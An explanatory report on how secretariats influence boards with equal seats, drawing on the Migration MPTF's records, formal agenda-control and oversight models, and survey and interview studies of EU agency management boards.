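# Equal representation and secretariat influence on boards that oversee shared programmes or frontier AI

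## What a multi-party board is and what its secretariat does

A multi-party board has members from several separate bodies, such as ministries, regulators, states or donors. It oversees something those bodies share, such as an aid fund, a research programme or, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence. Many of these boards work by equal representation: each participating body has the same number of seats and votes, whatever its size, contribution or stake. The members have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat prepares the next meeting, writes and selects the texts that members will vote on, and decides when to present them. In some cases it also runs the programme. The organisation that employs and houses the secretariat is the host body.

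### One decision, from concept note to minutes

The Migration Multi-Partner Trust Fund (Migration MPTF) has a fairly typical board. UN agencies set up the fund to support a non-binding compact on migration that the General Assembly adopted in December 2018, and it pays for programmes that two or more UN organisations carry out together. Under the fund's *Operations Manual* (2024), its Steering Committee has twelve members, three from each of four groups: UN organisations; donors; countries of origin, transit and destination; and "stakeholders" such as civil-society groups and companies. Seats are divided equally between the groups, so donors share three seats even though more than twenty governments have paid into the fund.

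The host body is the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. Its Director General chairs the committee. The secretariat, called the Fund Management Unit, works from IOM's headquarters in Geneva and reports to the chair. The 2026 budget in the Migration MPTF's *Fund Management Unit Direct Cost* (2025) pays for only two regular staff, a head and a programme specialist.

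Before the committee's June 2024 meeting, IOM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) submitted a concept note for a USD 3 million programme to help diasporas support climate action in rural areas of Belgium, Senegal and Morocco. The unit screens every such note. Some of its criteria are factual: at least two UN organisations must take part, and the programme may last no longer than three years. Others require judgement, such as the idea's "innovative value" or the quality of the consultation behind it. The unit then gives the committee a one-page assessment. It must also list the notes it found ineligible and explain why, so members know what it screened out but rely on its account of the reasons.

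The Migration MPTF's *12th Steering Committee Meeting of 21 June 2024* (2024) records that the committee received seventeen notes for that meeting and admitted eight to its pipeline, a waiting list for funding. The diaspora programme was one of the eight. The committee also made it a priority, which meant asking FAO and IOM for a full programme document.

At this stage the unit has more discretion than the formal rules suggest. It checks the document against the original note and examines the budget, expected results and risks. It raises any concerns with the lead organisation before the committee sees the text, and encourages applicants to send drafts early so that there is time to do this. Members read the version that results. The unit also convenes a Technical Group of experts from each member's organisation at least seven working days before the committee meets. The experts try to agree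 on a joint suggestion for each agenda item. The agenda and papers go out ten working days before the meeting, which leaves little time to consult a capital or head office.

In November 2024 the committee postponed its decision on the programme. The Migration MPTF's *13th Steering Committee Meeting of 22 November 2024* (2024) gives no reason for the delay. A donor may have objected, the experts may have wanted changes, or the document may have needed more work. The committee planned to meet again in the second quarter of 2025 but met in October instead.

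This time the committee approved the programme. The agenda in the Migration MPTF's *14th Steering Committee Meeting of 14 October 2025* (2025) allotted ten minutes for the head of the unit to present the Technical Group's joint recommendation. At that meeting, the committee admitted seven of 24 new concept notes, approved four of five programme documents, rejected the fifth and chose a replacement, "all by consensus".

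After approving the programme, the committee allocated the USD 3 million in January 2026 through virtual consultations. The Migration MPTF's *Addendum to 14th Steering Committee Meeting* (2026) again records the decision as consensus. Nine approved programmes were waiting for funding, and the committee chose this one, citing the money available, donors' earmarking and the balance between themes. Donors had been able to earmark contributions for climate-related programmes since 2024, which may have helped this programme. Under the 2024 manual, when the committee approves a programme by circulation, members have ten working days to comment, the chair proposes a decision with the unit's help, and the decision stands if nobody objects within a week. If the committee used that procedure here, a member who never read the proposal would count as having agreed.

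The unit also keeps the record of decisions and prepares the transfer request that the chair signs. For programmes longer than 18 months, the fund normally pays 70 per cent at the start. It can pay the rest without a new committee decision once the unit confirms that the programme has committed three quarters of the first payment and filed its reports.

Agenda control is the power to decide what is put to a board, in what form and when. Formal models of voting show how much it can affect outcomes. Here the unit had much of this control, but shared it with the chair and the Technical Group. Other boards divide it differently. In the Climate Investment Funds, which development banks run for climate projects in poorer countries, an administrative unit drafts the agenda, a committee of the banks reviews it, and any member has two weeks to propose changes. The funds' *Rules of Procedure for Meetings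 of the Trust Fund Committee* (2014) then require the members to adopt the agenda at the start of the meeting.

Many boards also have an executive committee (or bureau), a small group of board members that prepares decisions or takes some of them for the full board. The Technical Group does some of this work, although it consists of the members' experts. A few boards have board staff, analysts who answer to the board or its chair and not to the secretariat's management. The migration fund's unit reports to the chair, but the chair comes from the host body, so the other members have no board staff of their own.

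### Why partners choose equal seats

Partners could weight votes by money or population, as companies weight shareholders' votes by shares. UNDG's *Steering Committee of the Multi-Donor Trust Fund (MDTF)*, a UN template for country-level funds, lists principles for composing a board: national ownership, inclusiveness, balanced representation and a size small enough to make decisions. It doesn't argue for these principles, but the practical reasons are easy to infer.

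One reason for equal representation is that a ministry or agency that can stay out of a joint programme has little incentive to join if others can routinely outvote it. Any other formula would also require the partners to agree first on how much weight each should have. Another reason is that no partner is superior to the others. Each UN organisation in the migration fund remains accountable for the money it receives and spends it under its own rules, so a board that ranked the organisations would conflict with the way they already answer to their own governing bodies.

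Legitimacy matters most where some partners provide money and others receive it. Under the Climate Investment Funds' *Strategic Climate Fund Governance Structure*, contributor and recipient countries have equal numbers of decision-making members on the Strategic Climate Fund's committee. Recipients would find it hard to regard a committee with a contributor majority as theirs.

Boards with equal seats usually decide by consensus. The Climate Investment Funds define consensus as a procedure in which no participant blocks the proposal, and they add that it need not mean unanimity, since a dissenter can attach a note and let the decision pass. If someone does block, the committee postpones or withdraws the proposal. In the migration fund, the chair and two thirds of the members can resolve a deadlock over a critical decision, and the minutes name those who disagreed. At the RBM Partnership,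 an international alliance against malaria, the *Partner Committee Coordination Group (PCCG) Terms of Reference* give the decision to the chief executive, who heads the staff, when the group's members cannot agree, and the minutes record the dissent.

Equal representation probably makes the secretariat more important. Twelve bodies with no leader among them need somebody to find out what each will accept, and the secretariat is the obvious candidate.

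### What the secretariat runs and what the board decides

Some secretariats only serve the board. The UNDP MPTF Office's *Governance* page describes a country-level fund in which the office of the UN's senior official in the country advises the steering committee on priorities and allocations, supports its work and compiles reports, while the participating organisations carry out the programmes. By contrast, the secretariat of CADRI, a partnership of agencies working on disaster risk, is responsible for both managing and implementing the joint programme that the board oversees, according to CADRI's *Governance* page. CADRI's board of directors meets twice a year. The migration fund lies in between, since its unit manages the fund but the UN organisations run the projects.

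A secretariat that runs the programme reports to the board on its own performance, so members must rely on it to tell them when the work is going badly. A proposal to expand the programme would also expand the secretariat. A secretariat that only serves meetings has less at stake, but the organisation that hosts it may have a lot. IOM, for example, houses the staff who screen applications to the migration fund and is also the most frequent applicant. It is a partner in nine of the ten programmes on the fund's priority list of October 2025, though that may only reflect its position as the UN's migration agency.

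Boards also differ in whether they decide or only advise, and a single board can do both. The migration committee allocates most of the fund's money. The Migration MPTF's *Terms of Reference* (2024) leave allocation to the chair for one separate funding window, which mainly pays for delegates from poorer countries to attend reviews of the compact, and members may only make recommendations. Equal votes on an advisory body determine only the wording of its advice. Such a body may even need outside agreement to meet. The European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the AI HLG* allowed a simple majority of members of its high-level expert group on AI to stop a written consultation and ask for a meeting, but the chair needed the agreement of the responsible Commission department to call one.

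### Whom the members speak for

A mandated member speaks for the body that sent them, and that body can instruct them. The European AI Board consists of mandated members because EU member states designate them, according to the board's rules of procedure (European Commission, 2024). An expert member is chosen for their knowledge, serves in a personal capacity and takes no instructions. Here, "individual mandate" means a member's mandate from a body, not service in a personal capacity.

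A seat held under a mandate belongs to the organisation, and its occupant may change. A different person held FAO's seat on the migration committee in each of the four records from June 2024 to January 2026, while the same man headed the secretariat throughout. FAO was also a co-applicant for the diaspora programme, and none of the four records mentions its representative standing aside.

Mixed boards combine the two kinds. The steering committee of the CGIAR Research Program on Forests, Trees and Agroforestry, for example, had partner members and independent members, and chose its chair from the independent members. Under its *Current ISC Terms of Reference* (2016), the partner members had to represent the whole range of partners in their group, not their own institutions. They also had to collect the other partners' views on the proposed agenda before each meeting, so whoever drafted the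 agenda influenced what the partners heard about in time to comment.

### Influence, dominance and the unanimous record

A secretariat has influence when its work changes what the board decides. This is normal, and members generally want it. Few ambassadors, for example, would want to screen all 59 concept notes submitted across the three meetings described above. Secretariat dominance is a narrower idea, meaning that decisions regularly follow the secretariat's preference where informed members would have chosen otherwise. One bad decision does not establish dominance. Neither does a long run of decisions that the secretariat liked, because informed members might have made the same choices.

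Approval rates cannot show that difference. A hypothetical board considers 100 proposals, of which informed members would support 90. A dominant secretariat could word the other ten papers so that nobody notices the problems, and the board would approve all 100. A deferential secretariat could consult members beforehand and revise the ten until they were acceptable, and the board would again approve all 100. A third board might approve everything because hardly any members had read the papers, and they would not know whether the proposals matched what they would want.

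Refusals are not much better as evidence of whether a committee decides independently of its secretariat. At the three meetings, the migration committee considered 13 programme submissions (counting the diaspora programme twice), approved nine, postponed one and refused three. Each summary attributes the refusal to an assessment that the document failed the manual's requirements, and the secretariat screens documents against those requirements. The committee may have rejected three programmes that the secretariat favoured, or followed the secretariat's advice all 13 times.

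The approval of the fund's new Technical Support Window is similarly hard to interpret. In June 2024 the committee discussed using the fund to raise money for two sister services but did not decide. That November members showed interest but worried about the effect on the fund when fundraising was weak, and they told the unit to work out a proposal with the Technical Group. They approved the window in October 2025. Members may have held out for nearly sixteen months until the proposal met their concerns, or they may have tired of resisting an idea that kept coming back. The unit had an interest in the outcome, since by October 2025 it had merged some of its functions with the wider team behind those services.

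To tell these readings apart, a researcher would need the secretariat's recommendation from before members commented, and the members' own positions from the same date. Successive drafts would show whether consultation changed the substance or only the wording. Interviews, questions put to the secretariat and logs of who opened the files would help establish whether members had read the papers, though a member can skip a paper because a trusted colleague in the preparatory group has read it. Cases where the secretariat and the members plainly want different things are the most informative, and the secretariat's own budget is a likely example. The committee's approved budget of USD 738,300 limited the unit's spending in 2025, when IOM stopped contributing to its costs and the unit abolished three posts and created one cheaper one to stay within that amount.

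Whether a secretariat dominates a board also depends on what members would have done if they had been informed, which observation alone rarely settles. The most direct test is to give some members an independent analysis, or the options that the secretariat discarded, give the others the usual papers, and compare their choices. If the extra information changes nothing, the secretariat was probably giving members what they wanted. If it repeatedly shifts their choices away from what the secretariat prefers, the secretariat was dominating the board even though its decisions were unanimous.

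## Formal models of why equal votes may not give members control

A formal model uses assumptions about what members and staff want, what they know and what the rules let them do to predict how they would behave. It can show which conditions would make it possible for a secretariat to dominate its board, and so what a researcher should look for, but it cannot prove that a particular secretariat does so.

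In a simple example, a board of seven ministries with one vote each must set the annual budget of a programme they share. The ministries' ideal budgets are 15, 25, 30, 40, 50, 55 and 60 million euros, and each ministry prefers whichever budget is closer to its ideal. The secretariat's ideal is 70 million. The status quo is a budget of zero, which applies if the board approves nothing.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

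Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local referendums in which an official asks voters to approve a budget. Only the official, whom they call the setter, can make a proposal, and voters must either accept it or keep the status quo. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, though not necessarily for selfish reasons. A school superintendent, for example, may believe that schools need more money.

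Suppose the secretariat has this power and the board decides by majority. If the status quo is 0, the ministry that wants 40 will accept any budget below 80, because 80 is as far above 40 as 0 is below it. Each ministry's limit is then twice its preferred budget. The limits are lower if the status quo is 30.

| Preferred budget | 15 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
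| Limit if the status quo is 0 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Limit if the status quo is 30 | no increase | no increase | no increase | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The status quo is 0, and the secretariat proposes 70. The proposal passes by four to three, with votes from the four ministries whose limits are 80 or more. All seven ministries would prefer 60 to 70, but they never get to vote on 60. Romer and Rosenthal found the same result in an example where a highway department asks three voters to pay for a new bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a cost that all three would like to cut.

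Now suppose any member can propose an amendment, and the board votes on pairs of budgets until no alternative can beat the winner. If someone proposes 40 against 70, the five ministries that want 50 or less support 40, the one at 60 supports 70, and the one at 55 is indifferent. No other budget can beat 40, because four ministries want 40 or less and would reject anything higher, while four want 40 or more and would reject anything lower. The right to amend has cut the budget by 30 million, although every ministry has the same vote and the same preferences as before.

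If approval must be unanimous and members cannot amend the proposal, the secretariat must satisfy the ministry that wants 15, so it gets just under 30. Boards that decide by consensus come closest to this case. A veto is a strong check on the secretariat, but it gives control to the most reluctant ministry rather than to the members as a group, four of whom want at least 40. A veto also helps only members who know what the proposal contains.

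The status quo matters as much as the voting rule. Suppose last year's budget of 30 continues if the board can't agree on a new one. The ministries that want 15, 25 and 30 now reject any increase, so under majority rule the secretariat needs the votes of all four others. The ministry that wants 40 won't accept 50 or more, since 50 is as far from its preferred budget as 30 is. The secretariat therefore gets just under 50, instead of the 70 it got before. With free amendment the result is still 40. Under unanimity the budget stays at 30.

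If the budget is already 50, the secretariat cannot raise it, because only two ministries want more. But the secretariat can keep the budget off the agenda, which prevents the board from cutting it to 40.

Romer and Rosenthal argued that a budget reform before the US Congress, which would have made agencies justify their programmes from zero at least every five years, could strengthen the agencies. They reasoned that legislators who did not want a programme to disappear would have to accept whatever the agency proposed. Board members are in a similar position when a shared programme's funding lapses unless they renew it.

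### What could weaken the secretariat's agenda control

The setter in this model knows exactly what the voters want. Voters vote only once and make no deals, and the law fixes the status quo. A real board may meet none of these conditions.

Members may have their own information. Suppose the secretariat implies in its paper that the programme will stop if the board rejects 70, but the ministry at 40 knows that last year's 30 would continue. That ministry then votes no, and the proposal fails by four votes to three. If only the ministry at 60 knows this, it still votes yes, because 70 is closer to its figure than 30 is. So one member's information can be enough to defeat the secretariat's proposal, depending on which member has it and whether that member tells the others.

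Members can also recruit allies before the meeting. The four ministries that want 40 or less could agree to reject anything higher, which would leave the secretariat to choose between 40 and nothing. The ministry that wants 40 might give way, because it would rather have 70 than nothing. But the secretariat might give way first, because it would lose more than any ministry if the programme got no money. The result then depends on negotiation, and the secretariat's monopoly on proposals no longer settles it.

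In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe examined the range of bargains that a legislature and an agency might reach, and concluded that an agency that wants the largest possible budget doesn't necessarily get an excessive one. Laboratory evidence supports them. In the committee experiments in Eavey and Miller's *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (1983), a participant with a monopoly on the agenda could bargain with the voters but could not impose a favourite option. This counts against the strict version of the setter model, but not against the claim that agenda control helps the setter. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), controlling a group's decision through the agenda alone appears possible in some circumstances, but the limits of those circumstances were unknown.

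Alliances may be harder to break on a board that meets regularly. Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996), in *Getting to the Core*, had groups with two agenda setters decide two issues. Members would not join a new coalition if it meant voting against the interests of earlier partners, so an agenda setter had to consider who had worked with whom. But members can form alliances with the agenda setter too. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had laboratory committees vote on a series of proposals. Members traded votes even when a chair chose the order. The chairs still manipulated the order to their own advantage, and members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

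The three-person committee experiments in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) suggest that a rival source of proposals is not enough to give members control if it simply duplicates the bureau's functions. One possible reason, in the seven-member example, is that two secretariats that both want 70 may give the board the same proposal.

Repeated meetings may not give members more control either. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), the setter can make a series of proposals to voters who anticipate where each one would lead. She can still get her favourite outcome if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. A single budget figure doesn't meet this condition, because no majority wants to go above 40 once the board has reached it. A board that divides money among its own members does, because whatever the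 division, the secretariat can propose taking the largest ministry's share, giving a little of it to four other ministries and keeping the rest. Members who divide grants among themselves may therefore be easier to steer than members who set one number.

The model can also be tested. A worse status quo should lead to a higher budget if there is a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, but should make no difference if the proposal can be freely amended. Romer and Rosenthal proposed to check this in Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain amount without asking voters. The amount depended on a district's spending in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons unrelated to current needs. If the model is right, districts with a low allowance should spend more than similar districts with a high one. For shared programmes, a researcher could compare budgets that lapse if no decision is made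 with those that roll over. If the two kinds of budget were about the same size, or if secretariats regularly changed the substance of proposals when members objected, the strict model would describe those boards poorly.

### Why nobody checks the proposal

So far the ministries have known what they were voting on, and the secretariat's power has come only from control of the agenda. Expertise can also give staff influence, and Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, varied agenda control and expertise separately in committee experiments. Staff who know more than members have an advantage even if anyone can propose an amendment, because members won't amend a flaw they haven't noticed.

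Members could find the flaws themselves, but that takes work. Suppose a thorough check of one proposal costs a ministry €15,000 in staff time and saves the programme €100,000 on average. The seven ministries share the saving equally, so each gains about €14,300, and the ministry that does the check loses about €700. No ministry therefore checks, and the board misses a net gain of €85,000.

Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, showed how free-riding arises when identical members gather information that takes effort to obtain and then vote. They gather too little because everyone benefits from what one member learns. He also found that requiring a large majority, or unanimity, to change the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough, so members with a veto still need to scrutinise proposals.

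Lowering the cost of a check can still leave most proposals unchecked. If a check costs 12, a ministry gains 2.3 by checking when nobody else does, but it gains the full 14.3 if a colleague checks instead. The ministries could take turns, but if they decide separately and all behave alike, each will check only when it is fairly sure that nobody else will. In equilibrium, the chance that none of the other six checks is 12 ÷ 14.3, or 84 per cent. Each ministry then checks about 3 per cent of proposals, and about 82 per cent go unchecked.

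Suppose one ministry has 30 per cent of the stake, perhaps because it pays 30 per cent of the programme's costs. It gains 30 from a check that costs 15, so it checks, and the others benefit for free, although it still has only one vote. The problem here comes from small, equal stakes, which equal votes do not require. Partners who insist on equal contributions as well as equal seats may lose the one member with a reason to read the papers. Relying on that member also has a drawback, because it will look for the problems that affect it most and may keep quiet about a flaw that works in its favour.

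The ministries could also hire an analyst together. If the analyst's check costs the same 15, each ministry pays about 2.1 and gains 14.3. This is the basic economic case for board staff, but it works only if members can't avoid paying. Suppose any four contributions of 3.75 are enough to hire the analyst. Every ministry would like to be one of the three that pay nothing. In Newman's model, a committee can hear expert testimony only if a majority of its members contribute, and adding members makes each one less likely to do so.

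The example is deliberately a close case, so a small change can reverse the result. If a minister would get even 1 unit of credit at home for exposing waste, the ministry would check. So would a ministry whose own auditors had already done most of the work for another purpose. Disagreement among members may also lead to more checking. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that under a given voting rule a more polarised committee acquires more information. This is probably because members who distrust each other's judgement are less willing to leave the checking to someone else.

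Free-riding is one argument for small boards. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) concludes that a committee deciding by majority should be small but never have just one member. But members who don't check anything can still be useful. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, only one member becomes informed when information is costly, yet adding uninformed members makes it more expensive for someone with a stake in a project to buy the committee's approval. On the seven-member board, a secretariat that wanted to win a majority with favours would have to please four ministries, even if three of them hadn't studied the proposal.

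The free-riding account would be hard to defend if members with small, equal stakes routinely made their own checks, or if scrutiny stayed the same when a board grew or one partner took on a larger share of the costs. Surveys that ask members how they prepare for meetings give some evidence on this.

### Formal and real authority

A board that approves everything without checking may be acting sensibly. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal (here the board) has formal authority, and an agent (here the secretariat) looks for projects and recommends one. The possible projects all look alike to anyone who hasn't investigated, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

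If the board investigates successfully, it picks the project it likes best. If it learns nothing, it does best to approve the secretariat's recommendation, as long as the secretariat's favourite is usually better than no project. In that case the board could overrule the secretariat at any time but has no good reason to, so the secretariat has real authority without any formal power.

Staff put effort into finding projects partly because they expect to get their way. If the board often substitutes its own choice, they have less reason to try, so more investigation by the board is not always better.

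Suppose the board's best project is worth 100 to the board and the secretariat's favourite is worth 60 to the board. Let E be the chance that the board finds its best project, and e the chance that the secretariat finds its favourite. The board's expected payoff is 100E + 60(1 − E)e. In Aghion and Tirole's model, e falls as E rises. In a simple version, e = 1 − E, so the secretariat always finds its project if the board never investigates, and stops looking if the board always finds its own.

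With no investigation, the board gets 60. If it investigates and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, it gets 20 from its own choices and 60 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 38.4 from the secretariat's. The total is 58.4, so the board is worse off even before it pays for the investigation. At 50 per cent it gets 65. In this version, investigating leaves the board better off only if it succeeds more than a third of the time, so a board that interferes occasionally can do worse than one that trusts its staff or one that learns the subject properly.

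The result depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. If the secretariat's favourite were worth only 40 to the board, a 20 per cent success rate would raise the board's return from 40 to 45.6. The result also depends on what the board is checking. When both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, more monitoring makes staff behave better. Aghion and Tirole explicitly separate that case from the one they model. A board can therefore audit the accounts closely without discouraging staff from developing new ideas.

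A board's formal authority can also reduce what staff tell it. Staff may know something that would make the board's investigation easier, such as which few options are worth considering. They gain by sharing this if they expect the board's choice to suit them, but if they expect to dislike it, they do better to withhold the information, because an uninformed board will probably accept their proposal. Staff may therefore give the least help to the members who have the most reason to worry about them.

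A heavy workload also shifts real authority to staff. Aghion and Tirole argue that managers should take on somewhat more than they can supervise, because this makes their promise not to interfere believable. A part-time board cannot supervise everything either, so its staff can expect little interference even if the board did not intend this. Deadlines have a similar effect. In their model, the principal investigates less when a decision is more urgent, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without investigating. They add that staff might gain by submitting an unwelcome project late, although a careful principal could treat the delay as a warning.

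The model assumes that staff care about getting their own projects approved and that the board can't easily judge the options alone. It would count against the model if staff brought forward as many good ideas after a board hired its own analysts, or if well-informed boards approved recommendations as automatically as uninformed ones. How often a board overrules its staff is a poor measure of its control, because staff drop proposals they expect it to reject. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at who benefits from decisions and whom people in the organisation court. If ministries promoting a project lobby the head of the secretariat rather than each other, they presumably think the head makes the decision.

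### Seven principals and one secretariat

A real board has several principals, and when Aghion and Tirole divide the benefits equally among several partners, the partners usually investigate less, again because of free-riding. But suppose each of the seven ministries has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a problem from a quick read that takes no effort, and a closer look would take more work than any of them could do. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. Many members can therefore be better than one at catching problems that a casual reader might notice, but they are likely to be worse at catching problems that take a week to find.

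Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, showed that a secretariat can escape control even when its principals want the same thing from it. In his model, two legislative committees both value an agency's project. Each can pay for an audit of what the project should really cost, and both learn the result. For some audit costs, the committees do less auditing than would be best for them jointly.

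Better audit tools can reduce ministries' combined net gain from auditing. Suppose only two of the seven ministries have auditors, and learning the programme's true cost is worth 200 to each. An audit costs 49 and succeeds half the time. A second audit raises the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 50 to the ministry that pays for it, so both ministries audit. Together they gain 300 and spend 98, which leaves 202. If new software raises the success rate of each audit to 60 per cent, a second audit adds only 24 percentage points, worth 48, so one ministry stops. Together they then gain 240 and spend 49, which leaves 191.

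Gailmard's committees can also each reward or punish the agency on their own. Members of a shared programme can sometimes do the same, for example by earmarking their contributions. His model would fit less well where members can act only through a joint decision, or where they keep their findings to themselves. He also allows for private benefits, such as publicity for the committee that exposes waste. For some costs and benefits, the committees audit as much as they should. PoliSciData's *Congress Oversight vs White House Influence on Agencies* summarises a survey of US federal executives in which oversight by more congressional committees was associated with weaker collective control by Congress. That fits the model, but the summary is brief, and congressional committees have powers that most board members lack.

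Disagreement among members can strengthen or weaken their control over the secretariat. A ministry that distrusts the others has more reason to investigate for itself, and if it has a veto, it can block a proposal it objects to. But Aghion and Tirole note that where decisions are more collegial, an agent may be able to play its principals off against each other. On the seven-member board, the secretariat could tell the ministries that want 50 or more that only a budget of 70 will protect the programme, and tell the ministry that wants 40 that the alternative is no programme. This would fail if the ministries met beforehand without the secretariat and compared notes, because they would find that none of them wanted more than 60.

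## Surveys and interviews with members of European regulatory boards

The European Union has 35 decentralised agencies, whose work includes certifying aircraft, assessing chemicals and gathering data on drug use. A director and permanent staff run each agency, and a management board oversees them. Most boards give each country one seat and one vote, much like the seven-ministry board in the models above. Researchers have asked hundreds of board members who has influence, how they prepare for meetings and whether they can change decisions.

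Malan and Dimauro (2021) compared the boards of EU agencies in *The Management Boards of the Decentralised Agencies*, a study for the European Parliament's budget committee. The average board has 34 members. Most have one representative from each member state, usually from the ministry or national authority that works in the agency's field, and one or more from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Some boards also have members chosen by the Parliament, and observers can attend. The boards of three agencies that deal with work and training have about 85 members because they include a government representative, an employers' representative and an employees' representative from every country.

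Most boards meet two to four times a year. They adopt the agency's work programme and budget, and they appoint and can dismiss the director. Eleven agencies also have an executive committee. The drugs agency's committee meets five or six weeks before each board meeting to prepare the session in consultation with the director.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has two boards. All 27 national banking supervisors sit on its Board of Supervisors, which makes the main decisions. They elect six from among themselves to a smaller Management Board, which also includes the authority's chairperson and a Commission representative. The Management Board proposes the work programme and has some powers over the budget.

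The secretariat of an agency's board usually belongs to the agency, so the people who prepare the board's papers work for the organisation it oversees. The Commission has few votes on these boards and is not their secretariat, but it also has influence because it proposes the agencies' budgets and often shortlists candidates for director. Much of the research compares the Commission's influence with that of the member states, so it is indirect evidence about secretariats. It can show how a participant with few votes comes to lead a board, but it is less informative about how far an agency's own staff lead its board.

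### A minority partner with the highest rating

Font (2015), in *Policy properties and political influence in post-delegation*, surveyed national board members online between April and August 2011. She used 168 responses from 23 agencies, about 28 per cent of the people she approached. Members rated from 1 to 5 how influential the Commission, the member states and the Parliament were in their agency's major decisions. The Commission averaged 3.91, the member states 3.49 and the Parliament 2.63.

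On most of these boards the member states could outvote the Commission if they acted together, so the ratings are the reverse of what the seats would suggest. Self-flattery can't explain the result, because the respondents represented member states and rated the Commission higher. However, Font points out that national members who are critical of the Commission could exaggerate its power.

The two ratings also differ by less than half a point, and the second covers 27 governments together. An average of 3.49 could mean that all 27 have moderate influence, or that a few have a great deal and the rest have little.

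Font then examined which kinds of agency were associated with higher or lower ratings. The table gives odds ratios from her final models. Members of boards with a given feature tended to give lower ratings if its ratio is below 1 and higher ratings if it is above 1.

| Feature of the agency | Commission's influence | Member states' influence | Parliament's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation is its main task | 0.46 | no clear link | 0.31 |
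| More questions about it in the Parliament | 0.74 | no clear link | 0.74 |
| Larger staff | no clear link | 0.65 | no clear link |
| Founded after the EU's 2004 enlargement | no clear link | 2.05 | no clear link |
| More formal independence | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link |

The result for staff size is the most relevant here. If half the members of one board would rate the member states' influence at 4 or 5, about 39 per cent would do so on a board one unit higher on Font's measure of staff size, because the odds would fall from 1 to 0.65. Font treats a large staff as a sign that the agency's work is technically complex. She got a similar but weaker result when she used the presence of scientific panels as the measure instead, and no clear result when she used the variety of the agency's tasks.

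This is roughly what we would expect from Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority. The Commission's rating did not clearly rise in larger agencies, so the influence that member states appear to lose there probably doesn't all go to the Commission. Some of it may go to the agency's staff, but Font's question did not cover the director or the staff, so her figures cannot confirm this.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The models explain little of the variation between answers, and Font asks readers to treat the findings as suggestions for further research. Response rates ranged from 56 per cent at the police college to 4 per cent, a single person, at the satellite navigation agency. Four security and defence bodies refused to take part. The results may therefore mainly describe the boards whose members were willing to answer, and provide little evidence about the border agency, where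 only three people answered.

An agency's formal independence was not linked to how much political influence its members reported. If the legal text determined who controlled an agency, members of the more independent ones should have reported less.

### Aviation, sea and rail

Font also compared three agencies that are similar in many ways but differ in how much power they have over national authorities. The aviation and maritime safety agencies date from 2002 and the railway agency from 2004, and the Commission's transport department was responsible for all three. The aviation agency certifies aircraft and inspects member states. The maritime agency carries out security inspections and helps the Commission check that states apply EU law. The railway agency mainly wrote recommendations on technical standards. Font interviewed three Commission officials, five national board members and one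 member of agency staff in early 2011.

The Commission had the least difficulty on the railway board. It held only four votes there and the member states held 27, but an official told Font that the votes made no difference, because the board always found consensus and in practice had "no role at all". On the maritime board, a national representative found it hard to tell the agency and the Commission apart. The Commission also ran the selection of directors at both agencies.

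The Commission and the member states were more evenly matched on the aviation board. The board itself appointed the director and the heads of department, the Commission had to work harder to get agreement on the annual programme, and the member states sometimes outvoted it. The member states paid attention largely for defensive reasons. Many saw the agency's certification and inspection work as a threat to their own systems, and an inspection could lead the Commission to start legal proceedings against a country. The most worried governments kept in regular contact with the agency's managers and were active on the board.

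Members seem to have resisted the Commission most strongly in the agency that could affect them most. This fits the earlier point that a member with a large stake has a reason to check proposals, although three agencies and nine interviews can only illustrate it. Having a lot at stake can also silence members. Font found that some national representatives on the maritime board were cautious because the Commission might respond that their country was breaking a safety directive.

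Members of the aviation agency's board stood up to the Commission, but this did not give them control over the agency's specialists. A representative of a large country with a strong aviation industry told Font that engineers seemed to be piloting the agency, and that its technical level made it "almost impossible to have power". Such a country should have been better able than most to follow the engineers' arguments. This is one person's impression, but it is the closest Font's survey article comes to direct testimony about staff influence, and it comes from the board whose members were most assertive.

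### Decisions made before the meeting

Font's ratings show that members thought the Commission was influential, and her later interview study helps to explain how it gained influence with so few votes. For *Informal Rules and Institutional Balances on the Boards of EU Agencies* (2018), Font interviewed 60 people about 22 agencies between December 2010 and June 2011, including 23 from the Commission and 32 national representatives from ten countries.

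On at least eight boards, the Commission and the director formed an informal leading group, sometimes together with the chair. The chair might promote an item on the draft agenda or remove it before the other members saw the list. During the meeting, the chair might cut a discussion short, or let the Commission speak again after a few national representatives had spoken, so that it did not look isolated.

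More of the work took place in small preparatory meetings, which Font's interviewees described at ten or more agencies. The Commission, the director, the chair and a few national members usually attended. They set the agenda, settled as many disagreements as they could and tried to commit each other to a position, and the full board often just endorsed the result. On some boards, if the Commission objected at this stage, members found it almost impossible to agree on anything later. Most members of an EU board have no seat in these meetings, whereas every member of the Migration MPTF's committee can send an expert to its preparatory group, which does a similar job.

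The Commission also had power over directors' appointment and renewal, which would have given them good reason to court it. It could put forward candidates from its own ranks, as it had done at four of the 22 agencies, or draw up a very short shortlist. It could threaten not to renew a director's contract. One official told Font about a director who had treated the Commission as merely the 28th member of the board. The official said he was a nice man but had lost his job because of this.

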